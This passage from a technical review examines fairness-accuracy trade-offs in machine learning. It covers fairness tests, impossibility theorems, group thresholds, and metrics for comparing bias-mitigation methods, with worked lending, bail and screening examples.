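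Feng and colleagues also predicted how many daily activities 12,766 older Americans need help with, using marital status as the sensitive attribute, and reduced KS relative to the ordinary model. In a simulation with outliers, parity reduced accuracy more when they increased the built-in difference between groups from 1 to 5, as expected from the barycentre formula. Their proofs assume separate data for each of the two steps, but they used the same data for both in the experiments.

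### Testing whether a gap is more than chance

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, propose a test for whether a model's gap could be due to chance. It measures how far the data would have to move for the model to satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, and rejects fairness if that distance is too large for a sample of that size. For a linear model and the criterion of equal average predictions, their formula simplifies to

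$$T=\frac{p_A\,p_B\,(m_A-m_B)^2}{\|\rho\|^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the list of the model's coefficients. The numerator is the added squared error from the barycentre formula when the two distributions differ only in their averages. The denominator converts it from marks into distances between students' characteristics.

A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times to see how large a gap chance produces. In simulations, the new test wrongly rejected fair models less often than the permutation test and took 2.7 seconds on average instead of 36. The permutation test was slightly better at detecting small gaps or gaps in small samples, but the two were equally good above about 130 cases.

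Li and colleagues then trained six models to predict Portuguese students' final marks in mathematics and in Portuguese, without using sex as an input. In mathematics, the average predictions for girls and boys differed by at most 0.17 marks out of 20, and no gap was statistically significant. In Portuguese, all six models had significant gaps. Five favoured girls by 0.25 to 0.38 marks, and the sixth favoured boys by only 0.07. That 0.07 gap had a p-value of 0.01, while a larger gap of 0.09 in mathematics had a p-value of 0.71. Statistical significance is therefore a poor guide to whether a gap is large enough to matter.

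The predictions were also more accurate in Portuguese than in mathematics, which Li and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But a trade-off concerns different models of the same outcome, and marks in the two subjects are different outcomes. The test also cannot show whether the girls' higher predicted marks reflected higher actual marks, because the equal-means criterion does not use actual marks.

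They also applied the test to house prices in 506 areas of Boston, comparing more and less polluted areas. It rejected equal average predictions and equal squared errors at every pollution cutoff they tried. Buyers pay more for clean air, so here, too, a gap does not in itself indicate a fault in the model.

### How the same result can look different

Much of the apparent disagreement between papers comes from the choice of units. The table shows the same change, closing half the gap in the school with equal groups, reported under several conventions.

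| Measure | Base model | Half the gap closed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, in marks | 3.00 | 3.16 | +5% |
| MSE | 9.0 | 10.0 | +11% |
| Half of MSE | 4.5 | 5.0 | +11% |
| RMSE, marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.150 | 0.158 | +5% |
| Wasserstein distance between groups, in marks | 4 | 2 | −50% |
| Average squared distance to the barycentre | 4 | 1 | −75% |
| KS between the two groups | 0.68 | 0.38 | −44% |
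| KS between one group and all students | 0.34 | 0.19 | −44% |

The conventions in the table are all legitimate, but readers can convert one into another only if the papers state the formula and the group sizes. Agarwal and colleagues define squared loss as half the squared error and compare each group with the whole population, while Chzhen and colleagues compare groups with each other. With two groups, comparing each with the whole population always gives a smaller KS. Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*, use the average squared distance to the barycentre.

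Confusing MSE with RMSE is the most common risk. Zhao defines error as RMSE, but his 0.034 on the law school data is close to the MSEs of 0.040 and 0.046 that Chzhen and colleagues got from their better models on the same data. The figure is therefore probably an MSE, which would make the RMSE about 0.18, or 18% of the grade scale instead of 3%.

Rescaling the outcome hides the practical size of the error. If a grade average that spanned 4 points is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an RMSE of 0.22 is an error of 0.88 grade points. Multiplying by 4 returns the RMSE and the Wasserstein distance to the original scale, but an MSE must be multiplied by 16. Rescaling does not affect KS, so in a paper that reports RMSE with KS, it changes the error but not the fairness gap.

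KS also doesn't measure how far apart two groups' predictions are once they no longer overlap. If the model predicts 12 marks for everyone in group A, KS is 1 whether it predicts 11 or 2 for everyone in group B, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 mark in the first case and 10 in the second. KS is better when the school will apply a cutoff, because even a one-mark difference can then determine who gets a place. The Wasserstein distance is better when the predicted number itself determines what people receive, as with wages.

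The mean difference can miss a disparity, as it did for the lender whose scores averaged 0.6 in both groups. KS and the Wasserstein distance detect unequal spreads. If the predicted marks average 12 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 2 in group A and 4 in group B, the mean difference is 0, but the Wasserstein distance is 1.6 marks and KS is 0.16.

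## When theory says fairness must cost accuracy

For a model that predicts numbers, the loss of accuracy under demographic parity grows with the distance between the groups' predictions. For yes/no decisions, the loss also depends on which fairness criterion the lender adopts. A lender whose predictions are perfect loses no accuracy under equalized odds but can lose some under demographic parity.

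### A perfect predictor and unequal base rates

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 would repay and in group B, 30 would, and the lender knows exactly who they are. If it approves only those who would repay, its accuracy is 100%. But it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, which violates demographic parity.

To satisfy parity, the lender has to approve the same number of people in each group. If it approves 45, it refuses 15 repayers in group A and approves 15 defaulters in group B. That makes 30 errors among 200 applicants, so accuracy is 85%. Any other number from 30 to 60 also produces 30 errors, and numbers outside that range produce more. No rule that satisfies demographic parity can therefore be more than 85% accurate here. For two groups of equal size with base rates $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, the cap is

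$$1-\frac{|\pi_A-\pi_B|}{2}.$$

The rules that reach the cap differ in who bears the errors and how much they cost the lender. The last column is based on the same assumption as before, that one default loses as much as four good loans earn.

| Approved in each group | Group A repayers refused | Group B defaulters approved | Accuracy | Profit, in good loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 85% | 60 |
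| 45 | 15 | 15 | 85% | 15 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 85% | −30 |

Without the parity requirement, the lender would earn 90. Accuracy also depends on group sizes. If group B supplied only 10% of the applicants, the lender could approve 60% of each group with 97% accuracy, making all its errors in group B.

This lender already satisfies equalized odds without any loss of accuracy, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds partly for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They argue that predictions that match actual outcomes can hardly count as discriminatory, yet demographic parity rules them out whenever base rates differ.

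### Why the best rule has one threshold

Real lenders don't know for certain who will repay. Let $p$ be the true probability that an applicant repays, given everything the lender knows about them. An approval is right with probability $p$ and a refusal with probability $1-p$, so the most accurate rule approves everyone whose $p$ is above one half. If the two mistakes have different costs, the threshold moves to the break-even probability $c$, which is 0.8 for the lender in the table.

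The applicant's group does not otherwise affect the best decision, because $p$ already reflects anything the group reveals about repayment. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove this for judges who decide whom to detain before trial, where $p$ is the probability of a violent crime. Each detention adds $p-c$ to the total benefit, so detaining someone raises the total if $p$ is above $c$ and lowers it if $p$ is below $c$. A judge with different thresholds for different races must therefore either release someone whose detention would raise the total or detain someone whose detention lowers it.

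Applying the same probability threshold to everyone can require a different score cutoff for each group. For example, a lender that requires the same repayment probability from all applicants needs different cutoffs if people with a credit score of 620 repay more often in one group than in another.

### Why the best fair rules have several thresholds

Under demographic parity, the lender must approve the same share of each group. It makes the fewest mistakes by filling each group's quota with the people most likely to repay. When the repayment probabilities $p$ are distributed differently in the two groups, the last person approved in group A has a different $p$ from the last person approved in group B.

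Requiring equal error rates also leads to a risk threshold in each group. Suppose a court must detain equal shares of the harmless defendants in each group, and in one group it detains ten people with a 10% risk of violence while releasing people with a 40% risk. Releasing those ten would free nine harmless people on average, so the court could instead detain 15 of the people with a 40% risk, of whom nine would be harmless on average. The false positive rate would stay the same, but the court would prevent six violent crimes on average instead of one, with five extra detentions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use this argument to show that any rule without a single risk cutoff in each group can be improved.

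The size of the adjustment follows from a simple calculation. If the lender values both mistakes equally, approving someone raises the expected number of right decisions by $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. It also changes the group's approval rate, by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share of applicants, $w_a$. If the lender is willing to give up accuracy at a rate $\lambda$ to close the gap, it breaks even where

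$$p=\frac12\pm\frac{\lambda}{2w_a},$$

with a plus sign for the group that has the higher approval rate and a minus sign for the other. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use this formula to trace the whole frontier by raising $\lambda$ from zero until the gap closes. If one group has 90% of the applicants, the smaller group's threshold moves nine times as far as the larger group's.

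The table below applies these rules to an example with base rates of 60% and 30%, as before, and equal group sizes. The true probabilities of repayment are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.6 in group B. Each cell after the accuracy column gives group A's figure, then group B's.

| Best rule under | Accuracy | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
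|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 71.5% | 63% / 17% | 78% / 31% | 39% / 11% | 75% / 55% |
| Demographic parity | 67.9% | 43% / 43% | 59% / 67% | 18% / 32% | 83% / 47% |
| Equal opportunity | 68.9% | 47% / 40% | 64% / 64% | 22% / 30% | 81% / 48% |
| Equalized odds | 67.5% | 53% / 43% | 67% / 67% | 32% / 32% | 76% / 47% |

Demographic parity moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.66 in group A and to 0.34 in group B, which lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 15 for the perfect predictor. A lender with vague information has less accuracy to lose, so a small measured loss can be a sign of a weak model.

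Equalized odds did not reduce the perfect predictor's accuracy, but here it reduces accuracy more than any other criterion. At a false positive rate of 32%, the lender could approve 73% of group A's repayers but only 67% of group B's. To match the rates, it has to make some decisions in group A at random. Hardt and colleagues show that the ROC curve achievable under equalized odds is, at each point, the lowest of the groups' separate curves, so the group that is hardest to predict limits performance for every group.

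In 2016 they also estimated how much profit a lender would lose under each criterion, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They assumed that the lender needed at least 82% of borrowers at its cutoff score not to default. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Demographic parity was the most costly criterion here but not in the worked example, so the ranking of criteria can differ between lenders.

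Corbett-Davies and colleagues did a similar calculation in 2017 for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with the share detained fixed at 30%. They estimated that, compared with a single threshold, demographic parity would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and equal false positive rates would raise it by 7%. The single threshold would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants not arrested for a violent crime in the next two years, it would detain 32% and 14% respectively. These estimates measure crime by arrests, so they include any difference in how police treat the two groups.

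The conflict can arise even when base rates are equal. The same paper simulates two populations with the same average risk but more high-risk people in one. Using a single threshold for both still leads to more detentions and a higher false positive rate in that population.

### Rules that do not use the group

A lender may not know an applicant's group, or the law may forbid it to use the information. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derive the best rule from two probabilities, the probability $p(x)$ that an applicant with characteristics $x$ repays and the probability $g(x)$ that they belong to group A. For demographic parity, the lender approves if

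$$p(x) > c+\lambda\,\big(g(x)-w_A\big).$$

An applicant whose characteristics reveal nothing about their group has $g(x)=w_A$ and faces the ordinary threshold. If $\lambda$ is positive, an applicant whose characteristics are typical of group A faces a higher one. The accuracy lost by requiring parity depends on how closely the probability of repayment and the probability of belonging to group A move together. If they are unrelated, one threshold already produces equal approval rates, so parity does not reduce accuracy. If the characteristics that predict repayment also predict group membership, the lender can equalise approval rates only by ignoring some of what it knows about repayment.

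### How general the threshold result is

The early proofs covered a few fairness criteria. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends them to any values the decision maker attaches to right and wrong decisions, to partial as well as complete fairness, and to many group criteria, including some that aim to help the worst-off group instead of equalising groups. On the frontier between fairness and performance, each group has a single cutoff on the true probability. The result covers one fairness measure at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds, which constrains two rates.

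The cutoff sometimes favours the people with the lowest probabilities. Wilms and Heitz simulate a treatment that helps people who are ill and harms people who are not, and require the average benefit to be equal in two groups. Over most of the frontier, the best rule treats only the members of one group who are least likely to be ill.

This happens because the decision maker can close the gap by making the better-off group worse off. The most efficient way to do that is to treat its healthy members, whom the treatment harms, and then to stop treating the members who most need it. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, found the same pattern for equal precision when the required precision is below a group's base rate. A rule on the frontier can therefore be one that no hospital should adopt.

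Even ordinary group thresholds have a drawback for individuals, because two similar applicants from different groups can get different decisions (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*).

### Criteria that cannot hold together

In 2016 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a limit that applies to the scores themselves. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues summarise it, no score can satisfy three conditions at once except in degenerate cases:

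- the score is calibrated in each group;
- people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups;
- people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. A short calculation shows why. Let $m_1$ be the average score of people with a positive outcome and $m_0$ that of people with a negative one. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate $\pi$, so

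$$\pi=\pi m_1+(1-\pi)m_0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m_0=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(1-m_1).$$

With base rates of 60% and 30%, the fraction is 1.5 in one group and 0.43 in the other. The same $m_0$ and $m_1$ can satisfy both equations only if $m_1=1$ and $m_0=0$, which means the predictor is perfect.

Chouldechova reached a related result for yes/no decisions in 2017. It follows from the formula that links precision to the base rate, which rearranges to

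$$\text{FPR}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless precision is 100% or the model finds no positive cases. With a precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 70%, the false positive rate is 26% at a base rate of 60% and 7.5% at a base rate of 30%. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute could therefore cite correct figures.

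Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) prove in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* that, when base rates differ, the best rule that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds is no more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. For the lender with base rates of 60% and 30%, that means refusing all applicants and being right 55% of the time.

A report that gives only one fairness gap can therefore leave out others. In the worked example, a lender could truthfully report an equal opportunity gap of zero without disclosing that only 48% of the people it approved in group B repay, against 81% in group A, or that it approves a larger share of defaulters in group B. If base rates differ, a gap of zero on one measure usually means a gap on another. A report can avoid the problem by giving each group's size, base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, from which a reader can calculate approval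 rates, precision and accuracy.

### Why a real frontier differs from the ideal one

The ideal frontier shows the best accuracy that any rule could reach at each level of fairness, using the same information about people. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) separates the unfairness that remains on this frontier, which comes from the data distribution, from the unfairness added by how developers built the model. Real models fall short of the frontier for several reasons.

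**Imperfect scores.** Nobody knows the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues prove that setting thresholds on real scores is almost optimal under equalized odds if the scores are distributed almost like the ideal ones. The extra loss is at most $2\sqrt2$ times the largest difference between the two distributions, measured within each group and outcome. A difference of 0.05 allows an extra loss of up to 14 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak unless the scores are very good.

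Any estimate of the ideal frontier has the same problem. Sharma and colleagues' method needs only probabilities and group labels. When they took the probabilities from a standard model trained on the Adult income data, every other method they compared made more errors at the same gap. But a frontier calculated from one model's probabilities is ideal only for those probabilities, so a developer with better information about the same people could do better.

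**Restricted models.** A given type of model may be unable to produce a sharp cutoff in each group. Wilms and Heitz found that an existing training method blurred the cutoff on the Adult data, which lowered accuracy even with no fairness requirement. Chai and colleagues therefore estimate a separate frontier for each network design. They write accuracy and the fairness gaps in terms of each group's true positive and true negative rates, and search for the best combination that the design could plausibly reach.

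A developer sets thresholds on a finite sample and then applies them to other people. Chai and colleagues show that a combination of error rates that looks achievable on the test data may not be achievable by any adjustment made on the training data. A frontier calculated on test data can therefore overstate what a developer can achieve.

**No access to the sensitive attribute.** A lender without the sensitive attribute must rely on $g(x)$, and its best result is usually worse than with separate thresholds. Its model may still, in effect, treat the groups differently. The method that Wilms and Heitz examined did not use the sensitive attribute to make decisions, but it learned to apply a lower threshold to one group and a higher one to the other, presumably because other characteristics indicated group membership. They ask whether the law should treat such a model differently from one with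 explicit group thresholds.

Most real models lie inside the ideal frontier, so their developers can often improve accuracy and fairness together. The theorems show that a lender whose model is already on the frontier must give up one to gain the other, but they don't show whether any particular lender's model is there.

### The objection to the trade-off framing

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) object to framing the problem as a trade-off, because doing so assumes from the start that accuracy and fairness are opposed. The usual phrase, "the cost of fairness", also implies that fairness is what needs justifying, although one could equally speak of "the cost of accuracy".

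The theorems don't assume that fairness and accuracy conflict. There is no conflict for equalized odds with a perfect predictor, or for demographic parity when repayment and group membership are unrelated. But not every method built on the theorems avoids that assumption. Chai and colleagues cap accuracy at the level that ordinary training reached, because they reason that a fairness requirement cannot improve on it. On new data it sometimes can, as in Zhao's law school experiment, where a mild fairness penalty lowered the error.

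The objection about history is harder to answer. Cooper and Abrams point out that US lenders long denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters, so a model that matches such records is accurate only in the sense that it repeats past decisions. Suppose 60 people in group B would repay, as in group A, but the records list only 30 of them as repayers. A lender that approves exactly the people who would repay makes no mistakes and satisfies demographic parity. Yet its accuracy measured against the records is 85%, the same as in the first example, where the loss of accuracy was real.

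The mathematics is correct for whichever outcome the lender uses, but a lender with only the records cannot tell which of the two situations it is in.

Cooper and Abrams also object that equal rates are not always fair, since repairing past discrimination can require unequal treatment. Wilms and Heitz's result partly addresses this objection because it covers criteria other than equality, but all of these criteria still depend on group averages for the decision at hand. Corbett-Davies and colleagues count only the immediate effects of detention, so their calculation leaves out any effect of detention on later arrests. A defender of the calculation could include such effects, but would first need evidence of how large they are.

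Hardt and colleagues prefer to collect better information, which can improve accuracy and fairness together. Cooper and Abrams reply that this often means more surveillance of groups that are already heavily watched. They suggest asking how much surveillance is acceptable for a given gain in fairness and treating that as a constraint. This keeps the optimisation approach and adds surveillance as another harm to account for.

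The frontier can also help people who challenge a decision. Wilms and Heitz note that a discrimination case may depend on whether the decision maker could have met its goal with less inequality. If a lender's model lies well inside the frontier, the lender could have reduced inequality without losing accuracy, so it cannot defend that inequality by pointing to the trade-off.

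## Ways to compare methods that each have two scores

Someone choosing between fairness methods rarely has the true frontier. They usually have a table from a paper that gives each method one accuracy and one fairness gap. Suppose three methods for the lender's yes/no decisions have these scores:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.06 |

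Method B is better than Method C because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap. Ranking Methods A and B requires a value judgement, because B is two points less accurate than A but has half the gap.

Researchers use one of several rules to pick a single best method. The next table applies these rules to the three methods and to a lender that approves everyone. If 70% of applicants would repay, that lender is right 70% of the time and has no gap between groups.

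| Rule | A | B | C | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy − 0.2 × gap | **0.800** | 0.790 | 0.778 | 0.700 |
| Accuracy − 1 × gap | 0.720 | **0.750** | 0.730 | 0.700 |
| FATE score, with A as the baseline | 0 | 0.48 | 0.36 | **0.85** |
| Highest accuracy with a gap of at most 0.10 | **0.82** | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Highest accuracy with a gap of at most 0.05 | excluded | **0.80** | excluded | 0.70 |
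| Hypervolume, measured from accuracy 0 and gap 1 | 0.738 | **0.760** | 0.743 | 0.700 |
| Hypervolume, measured from accuracy 0.5 and gap 1 | **0.288** | 0.285 | 0.273 | 0.200 |

### Weighted scores and ratios

A weighted score subtracts the gap, multiplied by a weight $w$, from the accuracy:

$$\text{score}=\text{accuracy}-w\times\text{gap}.$$

Methods A and B have the same weighted score when $w$ is 0.4, so that one unit of gap counts as much as 0.4 units of accuracy. Method A scores highest below that weight, Method B scores highest between 0.4 and 2, and approving everyone scores highest above 2. Choosing the weight is a value judgement, so a paper that uses a weighted score should state its weight and defend it. The effect of a given weight also depends on the gap formula. Some papers add the differences in true and false positive rates, and others average them. The sum is twice the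 average, so the same $w$ counts fairness twice as heavily when the differences are added.

A weighted score can also miss a reasonable option. Suppose a fourth method has an accuracy of 0.805 and a gap of 0.075. None of the others beats it on both measures, but at every weight either A or B scores higher. This does no harm if the lender is allowed to choose between A and B by coin toss for each applicant, because that gives an accuracy of 0.81 and a gap of at most 0.075. A lender that must treat identical applicants identically cannot do that, so it may have reason to choose the fourth method.

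Other papers compare each method with an ordinary baseline model. The FATE score, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts the relative change in the gap from the relative change in accuracy:

$$\text{FATE}=\frac{\text{acc}-\text{acc}_0}{\text{acc}_0}-\frac{\text{gap}-\text{gap}_0}{\text{gap}_0},$$

where the subscript 0 marks the baseline. Percentages on both sides look neutral, but the formula ranks methods exactly as a weighted score with $w=\text{acc}_0/\text{gap}_0$ does. With Method A as the baseline, that weight is 8.2, which is why approving everyone gets the highest score in the table. If the baseline's gap were 0.02, the weight would be 41. The fairer the baseline already is, the more the score rewards a further small reduction.

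Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) show the effect on real data in *FairREAD*. They trained models to detect four conditions in chest X-rays and compared their method with ordinary training and four other fairness methods. For fluid around the lungs, their method reduced the AUC gap from 0.047 to 0.038 and had a FATE score of 0.218. For fractures, it reduced the gap about six times as much, from 0.164 to 0.107, but its FATE score was only 0.364.

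The ranking also depends on which accuracy measure and which gap go into the formula. When Gao and colleagues used accuracy and the equalized odds gap, the method FCRO scored 0.112 and adversarial learning scored 0.027, averaged over the four conditions. When they used AUC and the AUC gap, the order reversed, with FCRO at −0.029 and adversarial learning at 0.100. The decision threshold mattered even more. The same trained FairREAD models scored 0.197 with a separate threshold for each group and −0.493 with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. Accuracy was higher at 0.5 (0.871 against 0.736), but only because the models then classified almost every image as healthy and most images were healthy.

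### A limit on one of the scores

A simpler rule sets a maximum gap and picks the most accurate method that stays within it. The benchmark ABCFair compares methods this way. The rule suits an organisation that already has a limit to meet, and it makes the value judgement explicit. Its weakness is that a tiny change in the limit can change which method is picked. Method A wins if the limit is 0.10, but a limit of 0.099 excludes it.

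Using the same fairness limit for every dataset is also hard to justify. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, compare two imaginary sets of crime records, one from a place where crime rates are the same for every racial group and one from a place where they are unequal for historical reasons. Keeping the gap between groups below 10% might reduce accuracy very little for the first set and a great deal for the second.

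The limit can apply to accuracy instead. Franco and colleagues, who audited conventional and simulated quantum classifiers, counted a fairness method as acceptable only if it reduced the gap and kept overall performance within a preset margin of its own baseline. Several of the models with the smallest gaps failed this test. In one, a quantum classifier for skin images, the gap narrowed but the overall ability to tell malignant from benign lesions declined. Here too, the result can depend on where the limit is set. If the lender accepts a loss of two points from Method A, Method B qualifies, but if it accepts only one point, no method does.

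### Frontiers and the area under them

Most fairness methods have a setting that controls how strongly they enforce fairness, so each method produces a curve of possible results. Plotting accuracy against the fairness gap lets readers compare these curves without weighting the two scores or setting a limit on either. If one method is more accurate at every size of gap, it is the better method on these two scores. If the curves cross, the chart shows the range of gaps over which each method is more accurate, and the reader has to decide which range matters.

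The usual way to turn a curve into a number is to measure the area it covers. In 2023 Little proposed the area under the curve of the best accuracy at each level of fairness. Hypervolume is a more general version that handles any number of criteria. The analyst picks a reference point that stands for a very bad result, with accuracy $a_r$ and gap $g_r$. A single method covers the rectangle

$$\text{hypervolume}=(\text{acc}-a_r)\times(g_r-\text{gap}),$$

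and a method with several settings covers the area of all its rectangles together, counting any overlap once. If A and B were two settings of one method, they would cover 0.778 from a reference point of accuracy 0 and gap 1. Method C would add nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's.

Hypervolume never ranks a dominated set of results above the set that dominates it. When neither set dominates, the ranking can depend on the reference point. Accuracy 0 (the worst possible value) and accuracy 0.5 (what a coin toss achieves) are both natural choices, but B scores higher with 0 and A scores higher with 0.5. Hypervolume can also include area from results that nobody would use, such as a fairness gap of zero at 60% accuracy.

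*A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) uses hypervolume to judge medical imaging models on several fairness criteria at once, such as the gaps by race, sex and age. The accompanying open software, fairical, adds four other indicators. Two measure how evenly and how widely a model's results spread along the frontier, and two count the results that no other setting of the model dominates. The software plots all five indicators on a radar chart, one per axis, and uses the enclosed area as an overall score.

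The pentagon's area depends on the order of its corners. On the normalised scale, it is the average of the products of neighbouring indicators, so a model with perfect scores on two indicators and zero on the other three gets 0.2 if the two are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The count of undominated results also favours a developer who tries more settings. Özbulak and colleagues remove duplicates, but only those that differ by less than a millionth. The hypervolume and the chart of the frontier are more informative than the pentagon's area.

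### Many criteria in one comparison

Other recent tools report many measures separately. *FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) tested 12 fairness methods on seven healthcare datasets with six types of model, 11 fairness measures and four performance measures. It compared each gap before and after applying a fairness method, as both a difference and a ratio, which brought the total to 69,696 configurations. It then ranked the methods for each kind of dataset and each measure.

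Ranking methods by how many measures they win on implicitly gives some properties extra weight, because the measures overlap. Equalized odds combines two other measures on the FAIR-CARE list, so a method that equalises true and false positive rates could get three wins for the same result. A hospital that cares mainly about missed diagnoses would do better to compare methods on that measure alone.

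d'Aloisio and Moussa (2026), in *FairRF*, leave the choice to the user at an earlier stage. Their program searches through settings of a random forest and alterations to its training data, looking for combinations that do well on both correctness and fairness. The people responsible for the decision can then set their own priority between the two.

### The Fairea baseline

All these rules only compare methods with each other, and all the methods compared may be poor. Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed, in *Fairea*, a minimum that any fairness method should beat. Their baseline replaces a random share of the ordinary model's predictions with one constant label. This simple procedure closes the gap without using information about anyone's group.

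Suppose Method A is the ordinary model and approves 75% of one group and 65% of the other. If the lender overwrites a random half of the decisions with "approve", the approval rates become 87.5% and 82.5%, so the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The untouched half is still right 82% of the time and the overwritten half is right 70% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.76. In general, overwriting a share $m$ gives

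$$\text{accuracy}=(1-m)\times0.82+m\times0.70, \qquad \text{gap}=(1-m)\times0.10.$$

Method B has the same gap of 0.05 with an accuracy of 0.80, so it beats the baseline by four points. Method C also beats the baseline, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.772 at a gap of 0.06, although Method B is better than C on both scores. Passing the test therefore shows only that a method does better than random overwriting. The constant label should be the more common one, because overwriting half the decisions with "refuse" would lower the baseline's accuracy to 0.56, which is much easier to beat.

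*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes five regions that a method can fall into relative to the baseline. A method can improve both scores, worsen both, or gain accuracy while the gap grows. If it reduces the gap but loses accuracy, it is a good trade-off above the baseline and a poor one below it. Fairea also scores each good trade-off by the area between its point and the baseline. This area is about five times as large for Method B as for Method C.

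Hort and colleagues applied the test to 12 widely studied methods in 2021. In 15% of cases, the method fell below the line, and in another 34% it had lower accuracy and more bias than the ordinary model. In the larger study of 17 methods a year later, the best method beat the others in only 30% of scenarios.

The baseline does not work with every performance measure. Overwriting predictions with the majority label raises the share of majority-class cases that the model gets right, so on that measure overwriting improves both performance and fairness and gives no trade-off line to compare methods against. Chen and colleagues therefore used only performance measures that cover both classes, five in all, and paired them with four fairness gaps. One of these gaps, the difference in error rates, can remain even when every prediction is overwritten. In the Adult data, 31% of men and 11% of women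 have high incomes, so labelling everyone as low-income produces those same error rates and a gap of 0.20.

Fairea is also an easy baseline to beat for a model that produces scores, because it overwrites random decisions regardless of how likely each person is to repay. Separate thresholds for each group instead change the decisions about the people nearest the cutoff, so post-processing a good base model is a harder baseline to beat.

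### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group do worse. Suppose a hospital screens for breast cancer with a model that finds 90% of cancers in older women and 75% in younger women, with false alarms for 10% of healthy women in each group. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the hospital can close the gap in at least three ways:

| Change | Cancers found, older / younger | Gap | False alarms, older / younger |
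|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 75% | 15 points | 10% / 10% |
| Raise the threshold for older women | 75% / 75% | 0 | 3% / 10% |
| Move both thresholds | 80% / 80% | 0 | 4% / 13% |
| Lower the threshold for younger women | 90% / 90% | 0 | 10% / 25% |

With 1,000 cancers in each group, raising the older women's threshold leads to 150 more missed cancers, and lowering the younger women's threshold leads to 150 fewer. Both changes reduce the gap between the groups to zero, so a reader needs each group's rates before and after to tell the two changes apart.

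Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, make this criticism of the whole field. They argue that most fairness measures assume strict equality by default, and that methods built on them often make every group worse off or pull the better-served group down. Reporting one gap instead of each group's rate hides who was harmed. They propose instead to set a minimum rate for every group, which they call levelling up. In the example, a minimum of 85% would leave older women's care unchanged and raise false alarms among healthy younger women from 10% to 18%.

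A hospital can only meet a minimum rate if it has room for the extra patients. According to *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), an institution that wants to level up would not simply select everybody, because selection usually has harms of its own and resources run out. If the hospital cannot recall more women than it does now, each extra recall for younger women means one fewer for older women. Some levelling down is then unavoidable, unlike the levelling down that a fairness method introduces for no benefit.

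Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, reply that critics misunderstand what group criteria are for. They argue that an institution first needs an ideal of how to distribute benefits among individuals. Real systems depart from that ideal for some people, and a group criterion tests whether those departures affect one group more than others. In their example, ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, but only 40 units exist. Equal shares of four units would kill everyone, so the better ideal is to give enough to as many people as possible, which is eight. A group criterion then tests whether the two who go without come disproportionately from one group.

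On this account, a levelled-down screening programme fails whatever the gap between groups, because it finds fewer cancers than it could. But detection and the gap have to be checked together, and a paper that reports only the gap has not checked detection. The reply therefore supports reporting each group's rates as much as the criticism does.

Some philosophers defend equality even when it helps nobody, arguing that an institution can have a duty to treat people equally whatever the consequences. A hospital would find that hard to explain to an older woman whose cancer it had chosen to miss for the sake of equality. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise that still aims for equality but sets a minimum benefit for each group. If the minimums are the current rates, only the last row of the table qualifies.

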